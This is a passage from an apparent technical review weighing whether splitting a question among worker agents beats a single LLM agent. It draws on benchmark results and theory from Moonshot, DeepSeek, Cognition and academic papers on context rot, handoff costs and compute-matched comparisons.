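Moonshot also chose training questions that one agent could hardly finish within its limits, such as those that required searching many independent sources or analyzing very long documents. The questions included no instructions to work in parallel. During training, accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together.

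The finished model did better with workers than without on all three tests that Moonshot reports:

| Test | One K2.5 agent | K2.5 with workers |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (obscure facts) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (long lists of items) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own test | 41.6% | 58.3% |

Most of the 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp seems to come from not running out of context, which a single agent can also manage in a fairly crude way. Moonshot counted a question as a failure if the single agent in the table filled its context window. When Moonshot instead let a single agent discard its history and continue each time the window filled, the agent scored 74.9%. That leaves the workers 3.5 points ahead, based on a single run. Moonshot adds that the workers needed far fewer critical steps than the single agent that discarded its history.

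The step budgets were also unequal. On BrowseComp, the lead agent could take only 15 steps, but each worker it started could take another 100. Moonshot's own test contains tasks designed to reward parallel work, such as reading more than 100 documents or writing texts of over 100,000 words, so a large gain there is unsurprising.

The evidence on speed is stronger. On WideSearch, the system with workers reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as the single agent. The saving grew with the required score. As Moonshot raised it from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time rose from 1.8 units to more than 7, while the time with workers stayed between 0.6 and 1.6. This is roughly what we would expect for a long list of independent items, because extra items can go to extra workers without lengthening the wait. In its product announcement, Kimi reports the same 3 to 4.5 times improvement measured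 in critical steps, and an 80% cut in total running time in internal evaluations.

Moonshot advertises up to 100 workers for K2.5 and up to 300 for its successor, K2.6. In one demonstration, a user gave K2.5 a 24-hour recording of a complete video game, divided into 32 files, and asked for a web page with a timeline of events. The lead agent started one worker per file, read their reports, and then started nine more workers to cut out short clips. The split was obvious because the recording was already in separate files, but ordinary questions rarely divide so clearly.

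### Inputs too long for any one context

In most of these systems, the lead agent reads the user's request before dividing it. That fails when the request includes, say, 1,000 documents. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by never showing the lead agent the whole input. Their recursive language model works like this:

1. Software stores the input as a variable in a Python session. The lead agent learns only how long it is, how it begins and how to access the rest.
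2. The lead agent writes code to look at parts of the text, search it for keywords or cut it into pieces.
3. The code can also call another model on any piece and store the reply in a new variable.
4. The lead agent sees a shortened printout of what its code did, writes more code, and repeats this until it has put an answer into a variable reserved for the purpose.

The third step makes this different from ordinary delegation. A lead agent that has to write out every brief can manage perhaps a few dozen. A short loop in code can send a brief for every paragraph of a book, or even for every pair of paragraphs, which would mean 499,500 briefs for a book of 1,000 paragraphs. Code can also join the replies into an answer longer than any model could write in one go.

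Zhang and colleagues chose tests that differ in how much of the input matters. Each BrowseComp-Plus question depends on a few documents out of 1,000, and each CodeQA question on a few files in a codebase. OOLONG requires the model to classify nearly every entry in a long list and add up the results, and OOLONG-Pairs requires it to consider nearly every pair of entries. The table gives scores out of 100 for GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini as the worker. In the summarising column, an even smaller model condensed the text whenever the context filled up, and GPT-5 wrote the answer.

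| Test (tokens of input) | GPT-5 alone | Summarising | Code, no workers | Code and workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (6–11 million) | 0.0 | 70.5 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| CodeQA (23,000–4.2 million) | 24.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| OOLONG (131,000) | 44.0 | 46.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

The last two columns are the most useful here because they differ only in the workers. On BrowseComp-Plus and CodeQA, the workers added about three or four points. Nearly all the improvement over GPT-5 alone came from keeping the text outside the context and searching it with code. OpenCode, an existing coding agent, scored 94.0 on BrowseComp-Plus once it could read the documents from a file.

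The workers added 20 and 14 points on the two OOLONG tests, where keyword searches don't help much because every entry has to be read and classified. Letting workers start their own workers, up to three levels deep, raised the OOLONG-Pairs score further, to 76.0. OOLONG-Pairs had only 20 questions and OOLONG had 50, so the exact figures are uncertain, but it makes sense that splitting helped most where the answer depended on nearly all of the input.

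Using workers didn't help every model. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, scored 66 on CodeQA without workers and 56 with them. On OOLONG, workers raised its score from 43.5 to 48, but adding a second level of workers lowered it to 26. Zhang and colleagues found that the model often wrote faulty code, and workers that could write their own code made the same kinds of errors.

A model also has to find a good way to split the question. On LongCoT-Mini, a set of long problems whose parts depend on one another, GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7%, and the recursive version solved 50.6%. But the score on the mathematics problems fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. When Zhang and colleagues added hints on how to break the problems down, the mathematics score rose to 32.0% and the overall score to 65.6%. The hints came from people who already knew what kind of structure the problems had.

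Training can teach a model some of this skill. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 1,000 examples of a larger model working recursively. Its scores as a recursive model rose by a median of 28% on tests unrelated to the training tasks. It also ran more than three times as fast, because it made fewer mistakes.

Costs were often moderate because the lead agent doesn't have to read everything. A question in BrowseComp-Plus cost $0.99 on average, compared with an estimated $1.50 to $2.75 for GPT-5-mini to read all the documents once. On OOLONG, where nearly all of the input matters, a question cost $0.43 on average, about three times the cost of asking GPT-5 directly. A few runs went badly and cost far more.

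These experiments are evidence about coverage, not speed, because each call waited for the previous one to finish. Zhang and colleagues expect that running the calls in parallel would save a good deal of time. The two benefits are separate, since a single model doing one thing at a time can also benefit from small contexts. In the design studied in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), the model keeps a stack of contexts and reads only the top one. When it finishes a sub-problem, it passes back the answer and drops the working.

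### Many jobs at once

DeepSeek, another Chinese company, is more concerned with the user's time. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek drops enhanced coding agent with aim to rival Anthropic* (2026) covers the release of its "Super-agent" prototype on 31 October. DeepSeek's team observed that a person can follow only three to five active agent sessions. In its design, a lead agent called the Router receives all messages, keeps track of the work and assigns tasks, so the user deals with only one assistant, however many workers are running.

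IT之家's *DeepSeek 提出 Super-agent 架构设计*, a Chinese technology news article, explains how the design deals with the waiting that Anthropic described. A slow task immediately returns a message that it has started, and its result arrives later as a new event, so the agent can keep talking to the user in the meantime. DeepSeek has built this feature but hasn't switched it on by default. A worker can also subscribe to a discussion, so later messages about its task reach it without passing through the Router. A separate watchdog agent checks whether workers are making real progress and steps in if they drift from the goal.

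According to IT之家, DeepSeek's Super-agent finished half of its tasks within 12.4 minutes and 95% within 15.7, while an ordinary single session took 29.5 minutes to reach the 95% mark. DeepSeek ran each setup five times, and each run contained about 300 messages, of which about 20 were requests for work. These figures are easy to misread as the times for a single task. *DeepSeek представила архитектуру ИИ-суперагента*, a Russian news report, describes one task that took under 16 minutes instead of more than 29.

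That is a cut of nearly half for the slowest tasks, most likely because requests spent less time in a queue. But the test doesn't compare splitting with not splitting, because the ordinary session could start workers too. With about 100 requests per setup, the 95% mark also depends on the slowest few. The workload was artificial, and Lianhe Zaobao's *深度求索发布新架构 一个AI调度多个AI代理* reports that DeepSeek's team acknowledged the experiments didn't assess the quality of real coding work. The public version is a research prototype that differs from the system DeepSeek uses internally, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils ‘Super-agent’ design to handle multiple tasks in parallel*.

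A second test is more relevant to large groups of workers, because each worker adds to what the lead agent must read and decide. DeepSeek raised the flow of incoming events from about one a minute to about 40 a minute. The Router kept up by handling nearly three events at a time on average, and each call took 3.9 seconds instead of 2.5. DeepSeek still lists the Router's capacity to handle more tasks as an unsolved problem.

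## The case for keeping the whole question with one agent

People who prefer a single agent think that although a group of agents can read more, this often doesn't make up for the information left out of the agents' briefs and reports.

### Decisions that never reach the brief

Yan, whose company makes the coding agent Devin, argued this in June 2025 with an example. A lead agent has to build a clone of Flappy Bird, a mobile game in which a bird flies between green pipes. It asks one worker for a moving background with pipes and another for a bird that the player can move up and down. The first worker misunderstands and makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second makes a bird that doesn't look like it belongs in a game and moves nothing like the one in Flappy Bird. The lead agent then has to combine two parts that were each built from a misunderstanding.

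Sending every worker a copy of the user's request may not give them enough context to understand it. In a real product, the user and the lead agent have usually exchanged several messages, and the lead agent may have looked things up before deciding how to split the task. Any of those details can change what the request means, so Yan recommends that agents share their full histories with one another.

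Even full histories don't solve the problem if the workers run at the same time. Both workers know they are making Flappy Bird, but neither can see what the other is drawing. Each has to choose a style without being told which to use, so the bird and the background may look completely different. Yan argues that actions carry unstated decisions that can conflict, and by default he would rule out any design that doesn't deal with this. The simplest design that does is a single agent that works through the task in order and can see everything it has already done.

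The same thing can happen with the family's question if the Porto worker leaves heating out of the rent and the Lyon worker includes it. A single agent researching the cities in turn would still have its Porto calculation in context when it researched Lyon.

Such conflicts are usually easier to repair in research than in programming. If the lead agent notices the problem, it can ask again for the Lyon figures with heating excluded, whereas two incompatible pieces of code may have to be rewritten. Yan recognised part of this difference in 2025, when he approved of how Claude Code then used workers. They mostly answered well-defined questions, one at a time, which kept their reading from filling up the main agent's history. He still objected to running several at once, because their answers might conflict, and he doubted that agents could settle conflicts by talking to one another, as engineers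 do.

### What Cognition changed

Ten months later, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that some multi-agent systems now worked well at Cognition. In these systems, only one agent writes the code, and the others read, review or advise. He still saw little practical use of agents that write in parallel. He noted that most successful worker agents elsewhere also only read, for example by searching the web. His remaining objection therefore applies more to building software than to researching a question.

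One of Cognition's results goes against the advice to share full histories. When one agent reviews another's code, it finds an average of two bugs per submission, about 58% of them severe, and the review works best if the reviewer is given none of the coder's context. Yan thinks this is partly because the reviewer has to work out the code from scratch, so it checks assumptions the coder left unchecked, including bad instructions from the user. The reviewer also has much less text to process. These are Cognition's own figures, and Yan gives no comparable figure for reviewers that share the coder's context. The coder, which has the user's request in its context, still decides which findings to act on.

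Delegating larger jobs has been harder. Cognition's manager agents tended to write overly detailed instructions about code they didn't know well, and to assume that their workers knew things they hadn't been told. Workers didn't pass on discoveries that affected other workers, which Yan attributes to a lack of training on tasks that require sharing them. Better training might fix all of these faults, but a more theoretical argument holds that even perfectly trained agents would lose something by communicating.

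### What a message can carry

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, base their argument on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Roughly, processing data can't add information about whatever you want to learn from it.

Let Y be the right answer, C the full context that a single agent could read, and M the messages that workers compute from C. The mutual information I(Y;C) measures how much reading C reduces uncertainty about Y. Suppose four answers are equally likely, which is an uncertainty of two bits. If C settles the question, I(Y;C) is 2. If the messages only narrow the choice to two answers, I(Y;M) is 1, and someone who reads only the messages has to guess between them. Since everything in M comes from C (apart from random variation in the wording), M can't be more informative:

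I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M)

It follows that an ideal reader of C makes no more errors than an ideal reader of M:

1. Take the best possible method of answering from M.
2. Give C to an ideal reader, which can produce M from it exactly as the workers did.
3. The reader now applies the same method to M and is wrong equally often.
4. It may also find a better way to use C, so its lowest possible error rate is the same or lower.

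The loss can be zero, as when the lead agent needs only the date of a treaty and the message includes it. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) show in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* that, under a standard way of scoring probability estimates, the loss equals I(Y;C|M), the information about the answer that someone could still get from C after reading M. In the example with four answers, the loss is one bit.

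A good report keeps whatever affects the final answer, but a worker often can't tell what that is. The Lyon worker may have read that a school takes only children over eleven and left this out because nobody had told it the daughter's age. An agent with the whole context could go back and check the age limit.

### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that a single agent could hold C. If the workers together read more than fits in one context window, the inequality still holds, but it compares the group with a single agent that nobody can build.

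The theorem also assumes that the workers add no new information. Ao and colleagues say their result holds only "without new exogenous signals", and they count tool outputs and database lookups as new signals. A worker that opens a web page, for example, adds information that wasn't in C. The workers in most research products search the web, so the theorem doesn't directly show that a single agent would do better. A single agent with the same tools could, however, open the same pages if it had enough time and tokens. The theorem fits best where a planner, several workers and a critic all discuss the same documents, an arrangement that Ao and colleagues consider common.

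Finally, the single agent has to use C perfectly. Mutual information doesn't measure how hard information is to extract. For example, a list of 5,000 payments determines their total, so a message that gives the total adds no information to the list. But a model that makes mistakes when adding 5,000 numbers will do better with the message. *PACE* (2026) therefore limits Tran and Kiela's result to cases where both sides have the same number of thinking tokens and the single agent doesn't reason worse as its context grows.

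Tran and Kiela themselves extend the argument to agents that use their context badly. Let C̃ be the part of C that the agent can effectively use. The inequality then gives two results:

- I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;C̃)
- I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M)

Neither of these shows whether what the agent retains from its reading (C̃) contains more of what matters than the messages (M) do. The messages might contain more if they are well written and the agent loses track of most of what it has read.

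Tran and Kiela damaged the text given to Qwen3-30B, an open model, on multi-hop questions. With 30% of the tokens masked or replaced by random ones, a single agent did better than a chain of workers, but at 70% the workers did better. When Tran and Kiela instead deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the workers never clearly did better. An agent searching the web is much more likely to find irrelevant sentences than random tokens, so the test only weakly supports splitting. With undamaged text and equal budgets, the single agent usually matched or beat the groups of agents.

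### The cost of coordination

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, call the overhead of working through messages a "coordination tax". A single agent can draw on its whole history at each step, whereas a group has to compress that history into messages, which loses detail and uses tokens. The agents' understandings of the situation also diverge as each one acts on its own.

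How much extra work multiple agents do depends on how much they communicate. Compared with a single agent, Kim and colleagues measured 58% more work when workers reported once and never consulted one another, 285% more when a lead agent directed them, and 515% more when they also talked among themselves.

If the total token budget is fixed, splitting a question leaves less for research when each worker has to read the same background and write a report. Suppose a single agent has 20,000 tokens and needs 2,000 for background, leaving 18,000 for research. Five workers sharing that budget would have 4,000 each. If each spends 2,000 on the same background and 500 on its report, together they have only 7,500 left for research, and the lead agent still has to read the reports.

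Some tasks shouldn't be split. In one test, agents crafted objects in Minecraft. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A group split the job among three workers, one to research the recipe, one to check the inventory and one to do the crafting. The recipe took an instant to look up and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the crafting needed doing. Groups did worse than single agents throughout this test, but much better on financial analysis, where the parts were easier to research separately.

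### How accuracy falls as the context grows

A single agent doesn't have to coordinate with others, but its context grows as it works. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Chroma sells a database for retrieving selected text, so it has a commercial interest in this result, but others have found similar results. In *General Decision Models* (2026), the newer models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 also became less accurate as the text grew longer, and they used evidence near the middle least. The tests of evidence position used contexts of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, a small fraction of what current models accept.

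How much accuracy falls as the context grows depends on the task. *LEAPS* (2026) compared performance at lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and found that models remained fairly good at recalling facts but got steadily worse at tracking something that changes through the text. A single agent with a long context may therefore do well at finding one school's fees, but not at updating a shortlist as flats go off the market.

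The content of a context may matter more than its length. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tested models on a fact surrounded by different kinds of filler. With neutral text, four of the five models kept at least 97% accuracy up to 4,000 tokens, and one did so up to 32,000. With statements in the same form as the fact, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 tokens and above. The most harmful statements gave a different value for the same thing, and just one of these multiplied the loss at least ninefold.

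Splitting the question by city may be less useful than it seems, because it removes Lyon's rents from the Porto worker's context but leaves both of the websites that disagree about rents in Porto. Removing unreliable sources might help more than adding workers, and a single agent can do that too.

A long context can also cause an agent to miss instructions. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, gave arithmetic problems to gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The prompt began with an instruction to end with the answer on a line of its own. The model got between 3.5% and 6% of answers wrong at every length, but the share of replies without the required line rose from 0% to 25.5%. Nearly all of these replies still gave the right number.

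This weakens one of the main attractions of a single agent, because after hours of research the agent may no longer follow the parent's exact words, even if they are still in its context. Anchan and Sen suggest repeating the instruction next to the question, though they didn't test this.

### Single agents summarise too

An agent that works for long enough fills its context window. In 2025, Yan proposed using a separate model to compress the history into its main events and decisions, though he said this was hard to get right. The summary is also computed from C, so the data processing inequality applies to it as it does to workers' messages. A single agent avoids this limit only as long as it can keep its full history.

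The model that summarises a single agent's history has material on the whole question, so it can recognise that Porto's school deposit might matter for Valencia. A worker writes its report after seeing only its own part. However, a single agent on a long job may have to summarise its own summaries, losing a little more detail each time.

Evidence is mixed on how much these summaries lose. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that leading models lose little or no accuracy on a broad range of long tasks when they compress their context frequently. Working with a long context can also cost up to seven times as much as compressing it. The accuracy result agrees with Moonshot's finding that a single agent that discarded its history did nearly as well as a group of agents on BrowseComp.

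*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found the opposite. Agents did best with an unaltered history, where each doubling of the number of steps multiplied their odds of success by about 0.64, compared with about 0.50 for a compressed history. An agent with a 50% chance of success would thus fall to about 39% after a doubling with an unaltered history, and to 33% with a compressed one. Padding the history with extra text lowered success but didn't make this decline steeper, so the number of dependent steps seemed to do more harm than the length of the history. If so, passing a chain of steps between fresh agents wouldn't help much, because the agents would still have to carry out every step. The method of compression may explain the disagreement, since cutting a history short is much cruder than summarising it well.

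Compression may also help by keeping an agent searching. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, found that four leading models often gave up on long searches, or gave an uncertain wrong answer, long before their windows were full. Methods that shortened the context got them to search further. Starting a new worker might have the same effect, but a single agent can get it without splitting the question.

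### When a fresh start pays off

Anchan and Sen combine the two costs in one model. An agent that keeps its history pays an "attention tax", because it makes more mistakes as its context grows. An agent that starts afresh from a note pays a "handoff tax" for whatever the note leaves out. Let ε(c) be the chance that a step fails when the context has length c, and let g(c) = −log(1 − ε(c)), which turns the product of many success rates into a sum. If a fresh agent takes over at every step, splitting wins over L steps when:

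Σₜ₌₂ᴸ [ g(cₜ) − g(c_fresh) ] > (L − 1) · h

Here cₜ is the single agent's context at step t, c_fresh is the much shorter context of a fresh agent, and h is the accuracy lost in one handoff. If accuracy doesn't depend on context length, the left side is zero and splitting is never better, as Tran and Kiela conclude. In Anchan and Sen's illustration, a fresh agent fails about 1% of the time, while a single agent's failure rate rises to 5% by step 22 and 19% by step 100. If a handoff loses about 2%, splitting becomes the better choice at step 22.

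Another test of the model used an account ledger, again with gpt-oss-20b. Each transaction changed the balance and took up about 400 tokens. Some referred back to an earlier transaction without repeating the amount. The single agent kept every transaction in its context, and its failure rate per step rose from 2.7% when the context was below 2,000 tokens to 71% when it was above 36,000. In the split system, each agent handled five transactions and wrote a short note for the next agent. The table shows how often each system reached the correct final balance.

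| Transactions | Single agent | Agents with notes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

Anchan and Sen had predicted from separate measurements that splitting would do better on ledgers with more than about ten transactions, but they didn't test any ledgers that short. The split system also had extra tokens for writing its notes. And the agents worked one after another, so the experiment is better evidence about fresh contexts than about parallel work.

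The task was also unusually well suited to handoffs. References to earlier transactions reached back at most twelve steps, and each note had to list the last twelve transactions, so the task's designers had specified exactly what the next agent would need. Anchan and Sen cite an even clearer case, in which Meyerson and colleagues solved a million-step version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle without an error by giving each step to fresh agents. The position of the disks completely describes the state of the puzzle, so passing it on loses nothing. But when a worker reports on schools in Lyon, nobody can list in advance everything that might matter to the family.

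## Whether splitting still helps when both sides get the same computing budget

A group of agents usually reads and writes more text than a single agent, so a higher score might come entirely from the extra text rather than from splitting the question. This could be true of Anthropic's 90.2% gain, since token use alone explained most of the variation in its BrowseComp scores.

To compare a single agent with a group on the same budget, a researcher first has to choose what to count. Suppose the single agent reads 100,000 tokens and writes 5,000, while the group reads 90,000 and writes 15,000. Both have used 105,000 tokens, but the group has written three times as much. That could matter a lot, because current models do much of their reasoning in "thinking" text that they write before answering. A budget can also limit steps, money or time, and which side looks better can depend on the choice.

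### Chains of facts, without a search tool

Tran and Kiela limited thinking tokens. Prompts and final answers didn't count towards the limit, which slightly favours groups, because every worker can read the question again without using any of the token budget.

The questions came from two sets of multi-hop questions, FRAMES and MuSiQue, with MuSiQue limited to questions that require four linked facts. The four models tested were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None had a search tool, so they had to answer from what they had learned in training.

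A single agent could spend the whole budget on one attempt. In the parallel split, a planner wrote independent sub-questions, the workers shared the budget equally, and an aggregator combined their answers. In the sequential split, each worker also saw the answers of the workers before it. Workers in both designs received the original question along with their own part, so they could see the user's request even if their brief was poor. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over the four models and both sets of questions. It also includes debate, which doesn't split the question, for comparison.

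| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Parallel split | Sequential split | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.322 | 0.364 | 0.370 |
| 500 | 0.390 | 0.342 | 0.376 | 0.380 |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.369 | 0.379 | 0.388 |
| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.399 | 0.387 | 0.420 |

A single agent had the best average at every budget except the smallest. The parallel split was 4.9 percentage points behind at 1,000 tokens and 2.7 behind at 10,000. Debate came closer, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue it beat the single agent at the largest budget, 45.8% to 42.8%. These results are therefore stronger evidence against splitting a question than against using several agents.

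The reversal in favor of splitting at 100 tokens comes almost entirely from one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which went over its budget. Google treats the limit as a guide, and the model reported using 84 thinking tokens per question when working alone and between 219 and 294 with the parallel split. The other three models averaged 27.4% alone and 27.5% with the split. A budget of 100 tokens is too small for useful reasoning in either design.

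When the token limit was high, the agents used only part of it. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, Qwen3-30B averaged 1,462 thinking tokens per MuSiQue question when it worked alone and 3,510 when it split the question. It was still slightly more accurate alone, at 27.1% against 25.4%. But its low token use also means that a single agent may stop long before its budget runs out. Tran and Kiela tried asking the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on MuSiQue from 33.8% to 36.9% but didn't consistently help the open models.

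Splitting in parallel was unusually hard here because the planner had to write independent sub-questions, although the facts in a four-hop question form a chain, as in the Camp David example. A worker that sees the whole question can work through the earlier links itself, but then several workers repeat the same reasoning on smaller budgets.

The sequential split suits a chain much better, but it still scored 3.9 points lower than the single agent at both 1,000 and 10,000 tokens. This is stronger evidence against decomposition, though it may not hold for every model. When Tran and Kiela removed the token limit and compared five Gemini models on MuSiQue, the single agent led by 3.9 points with one model and by no more than 0.3 with the other four. With Gemini 3 Pro, the single agent led by 49.1% to 48.9%.

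They also looked at how the two designs failed. On 1,175 MuSiQue questions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 thinking tokens, the results were:

| | Sequential split right | Sequential split wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One agent right | 265 | 124 |
| One agent wrong | 72 | 714 |

Tran and Kiela conclude that a single agent tends to explore too little, while a group tends to drift away from the question. In the 72 cases that only the group got right, the group's reasoning covered an average of 9.5 people, places and other entities, and the single agent's covered 4.8. In the 124 cases that only the single agent got right, its reasoning stayed closer to the wording of the question. In 23 of those, the group wrote down the right answer while thinking but then gave a different one.

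The diagnosis is plausible but tentative. The Gemini group covered about twice as many entities even when both designs were right, and with Qwen3-30B the two designs covered nearly the same number. It is clearer that the designs often fail on different questions. Choosing the right answer whenever either design found it would have scored 39%, compared with 33% for the single agent.

In Tran and Kiela's experiment with damaged text, software corrupted the model's own reasoning rather than the question or any documents. When the software replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent's score fell from 26.0% to 20.0%, while the sequential group's fell only from 22.9% to 22.5%. The software left the workers' short written answers intact, and having these clean notes to start from probably protected the group. A single agent could get some of the same protection by writing down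 its intermediate results.

All this concerns how best to use a fixed computing budget on a question that fits in a sentence or two. It leaves out the main practical reason for splitting, which is to cover more material than a single agent can read.

### Six kinds of task, with tools

Kim and colleagues tested agents with tools on tasks that take many steps. The latest version of their study covers 260 configurations, which combine nine models, five designs and six benchmarks (one model was no longer available for the last two benchmarks). The five designs were a single agent; independent workers whose reports were simply joined by software; a lead agent with workers; a group that debated; and a hybrid in which workers had a lead agent but could also talk to one another. The lead-agent design is the closest to question decomposition.

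| Benchmark | One agent | Change with a lead agent | Change with the best group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +80.8% (lead agent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% (debate) |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% (debate) |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | −3.1% | −2.1% (hybrid) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% (independent) |
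| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | −39.1% (hybrid) |

The changes are relative, so the 80.8% gain on financial analysis is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. The worst result was a 70.0% fall for independent workers on PlanCraft, from 56.8% to 17.0%. The average change across all group designs and benchmarks was only −0.3% because large gains and losses offset each other.

The agents' records help to explain the two extremes. A question about a merger divides naturally into news and regulation, company filings, and effects on operations. The single agent searched these one after another and didn't get far into any of them, whereas a lead agent could give each to a worker and combine the reports. In PlanCraft, each move changes which moves are possible next, so agents that plan their parts separately are working from an outdated state of the game.

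Web research falls in between. Surprisingly, the lead agent barely improved results on BrowseComp-Plus, even though searches can run independently. Kim and colleagues suggest that agents on such open-ended tasks can't easily verify what the others tell them. The form of the questions may matter too, since the answer to each is a single obscure fact, and if one worker finds it, the other workers' reports add nothing.

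It isn't clear how equal the budgets were. Kim and colleagues set the same limit on total rounds of work and report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for all designs. But the single agent and the lead-agent design succeeded about equally often overall (46.6% and 46.3%), and the single agent had 3.1 times as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which would imply that the lead-agent design used about three times as many tokens. Perhaps the successes-per-token figure includes text that the 4,800 average leaves out, such as messages between agents.

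If the groups did use more tokens, some of their gain on financial analysis may come from the extra tokens. Their losses are easier to interpret, because more tokens would only have helped them. The results on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench are much less reliable than the others, because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks, which leaves an uncertainty of about 20 percentage points either way.

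Larger groups also spend more of their effort on coordination. Kim and colleagues estimate the total number of turns for n agents as:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Doubling a group from three agents to six nearly triples the number of turns, from about 24 to 69. The paper concludes that, on a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once the group has more than three or four members. This limit seems too strict as a general rule, since Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents in the paper's own test of group size.

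### Where the 45% threshold comes from

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The figure comes from a regression on all 260 configurations. Let P be the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. If everything else in the regression stays the same, the effect of adding agents is proportional to:

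0.040 − 0.236 × P

The effect is zero when P = 0.040 / 0.236, or about 0.17, which converts to a success rate of roughly 45%. Above that rate, adding agents lowers the predicted score. This makes sense because a strong single agent leaves little for a group to improve, while coordination still adds overhead.

The exact threshold is much less certain than it sounds. The 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155. That range alone would put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

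Kim and colleagues call falling returns their most robust finding, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest. When they repeated the analysis to allow for similarity among results from the same benchmark, the term that represents falling returns (the −0.236 above) did not remain significant. The single agent's own score did, but its coefficient is positive, which means roughly that every design does well on the tasks that one agent does well on.

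The benchmark averages support half of the rule. Adding a lead agent and workers made results worse on all three benchmarks where the single agent scored above 45%. On the three where it scored below 45%, results improved greatly on one, stayed level on another and got worse on the third. There is room for improvement when a single agent does poorly, but splitting the task may not improve the results.

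They also conclude that groups do badly on tasks with many tools, but the averages give this little support. On WorkBench, which has 16 tools, groups with any communication did about as well as the single agent or better. On Terminal-Bench, which has two, the lead-agent design's success rate was nearly a fifth lower than the single agent's.

### What "17.2 times the errors" means

According to Kim and colleagues, errors grew 17.2-fold when workers' reports went unchecked and 4.4-fold when a lead agent reviewed their work. A single agent failed 53.4% of tasks, so no group could fail even twice as many, and the 17.2-fold figure can't mean 17 times as many wrong answers.

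There are two measures of error amplification in the study. The task-level factor compares how often a group and a single agent fail:

A(task) = E(group) / E(single)

Here E is the share of tasks failed. Kim and colleagues put this factor at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Calculated from the overall success rates, it is 0.630 / 0.534 = 1.18 for independent workers and 0.537 / 0.534 = 1.01 for a lead agent with workers. The much larger figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors, which estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the agents' records.

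The trace-level factor doesn't predict performance once the regression includes the other measures of coordination. Its coefficient is 0.014, with a p-value of 0.658, so an estimate at least this far from zero would be common even if the factor had no effect. This may be partly because Kim and colleagues used a single value for each design across all six benchmarks. With only five values, the regression can hardly separate error amplification from the other differences between the designs.

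Another term lets the effect vary with how well a single agent does. Its sign suggests that amplification does more harm on tasks where one agent already succeeds (p = 0.022), but the term doesn't remain significant after a correction for testing 19 terms.

Checking may still be useful. Designs in which a lead agent or other agents reviewed the work made an average of 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent workers made 4.6% more. But the large multiples aren't a good reason to expect one design to answer more questions correctly than another.

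### Finding where a task comes apart

*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task's structure precisely, using a dependency graph of the steps an agent takes. A later step depends on an earlier one if deleting the earlier one from the agent's history would make its next action noticeably worse. Arrows in the graph represent these dependencies, and a bridge edge is an arrow whose removal would split the graph into two unconnected parts.

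Take a version of the family's question with only two cities:

- Porto schools → Porto flats
- Porto schools → Porto summary
- Porto flats → Porto summary
- Porto summary → choice
- Lyon schools → Lyon flats
- Lyon schools → Lyon summary
- Lyon flats → Lyon summary
- Lyon summary → choice

The arrow from the Porto summary to the choice is a bridge edge, because removing it cuts off everything about Porto. The same is true of the matching arrow for Lyon. The arrow from Porto schools to Porto flats is not a bridge edge, because both steps would still connect through the summary. Each city can therefore go to its own worker, which needs to pass on only a summary.

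Now suppose the family wants flats of the same size in both cities, so the Lyon search has to use the size that the Porto search settled on. This adds one arrow, from Porto flats to Lyon flats, which leaves the graph with no bridge edges. For example, removing the arrow from the Porto summary to the choice no longer cuts Porto off, because Porto still connects to the rest through Lyon.

This definition is quite strict because it counts links without measuring how much information each one carries. A family that needs to pass on a single number (the size of a flat) gets the same graph as one that needs to pass on a long list of conditions. If a lead agent saw the link in advance, it could remove the problem by stating the size in both briefs.

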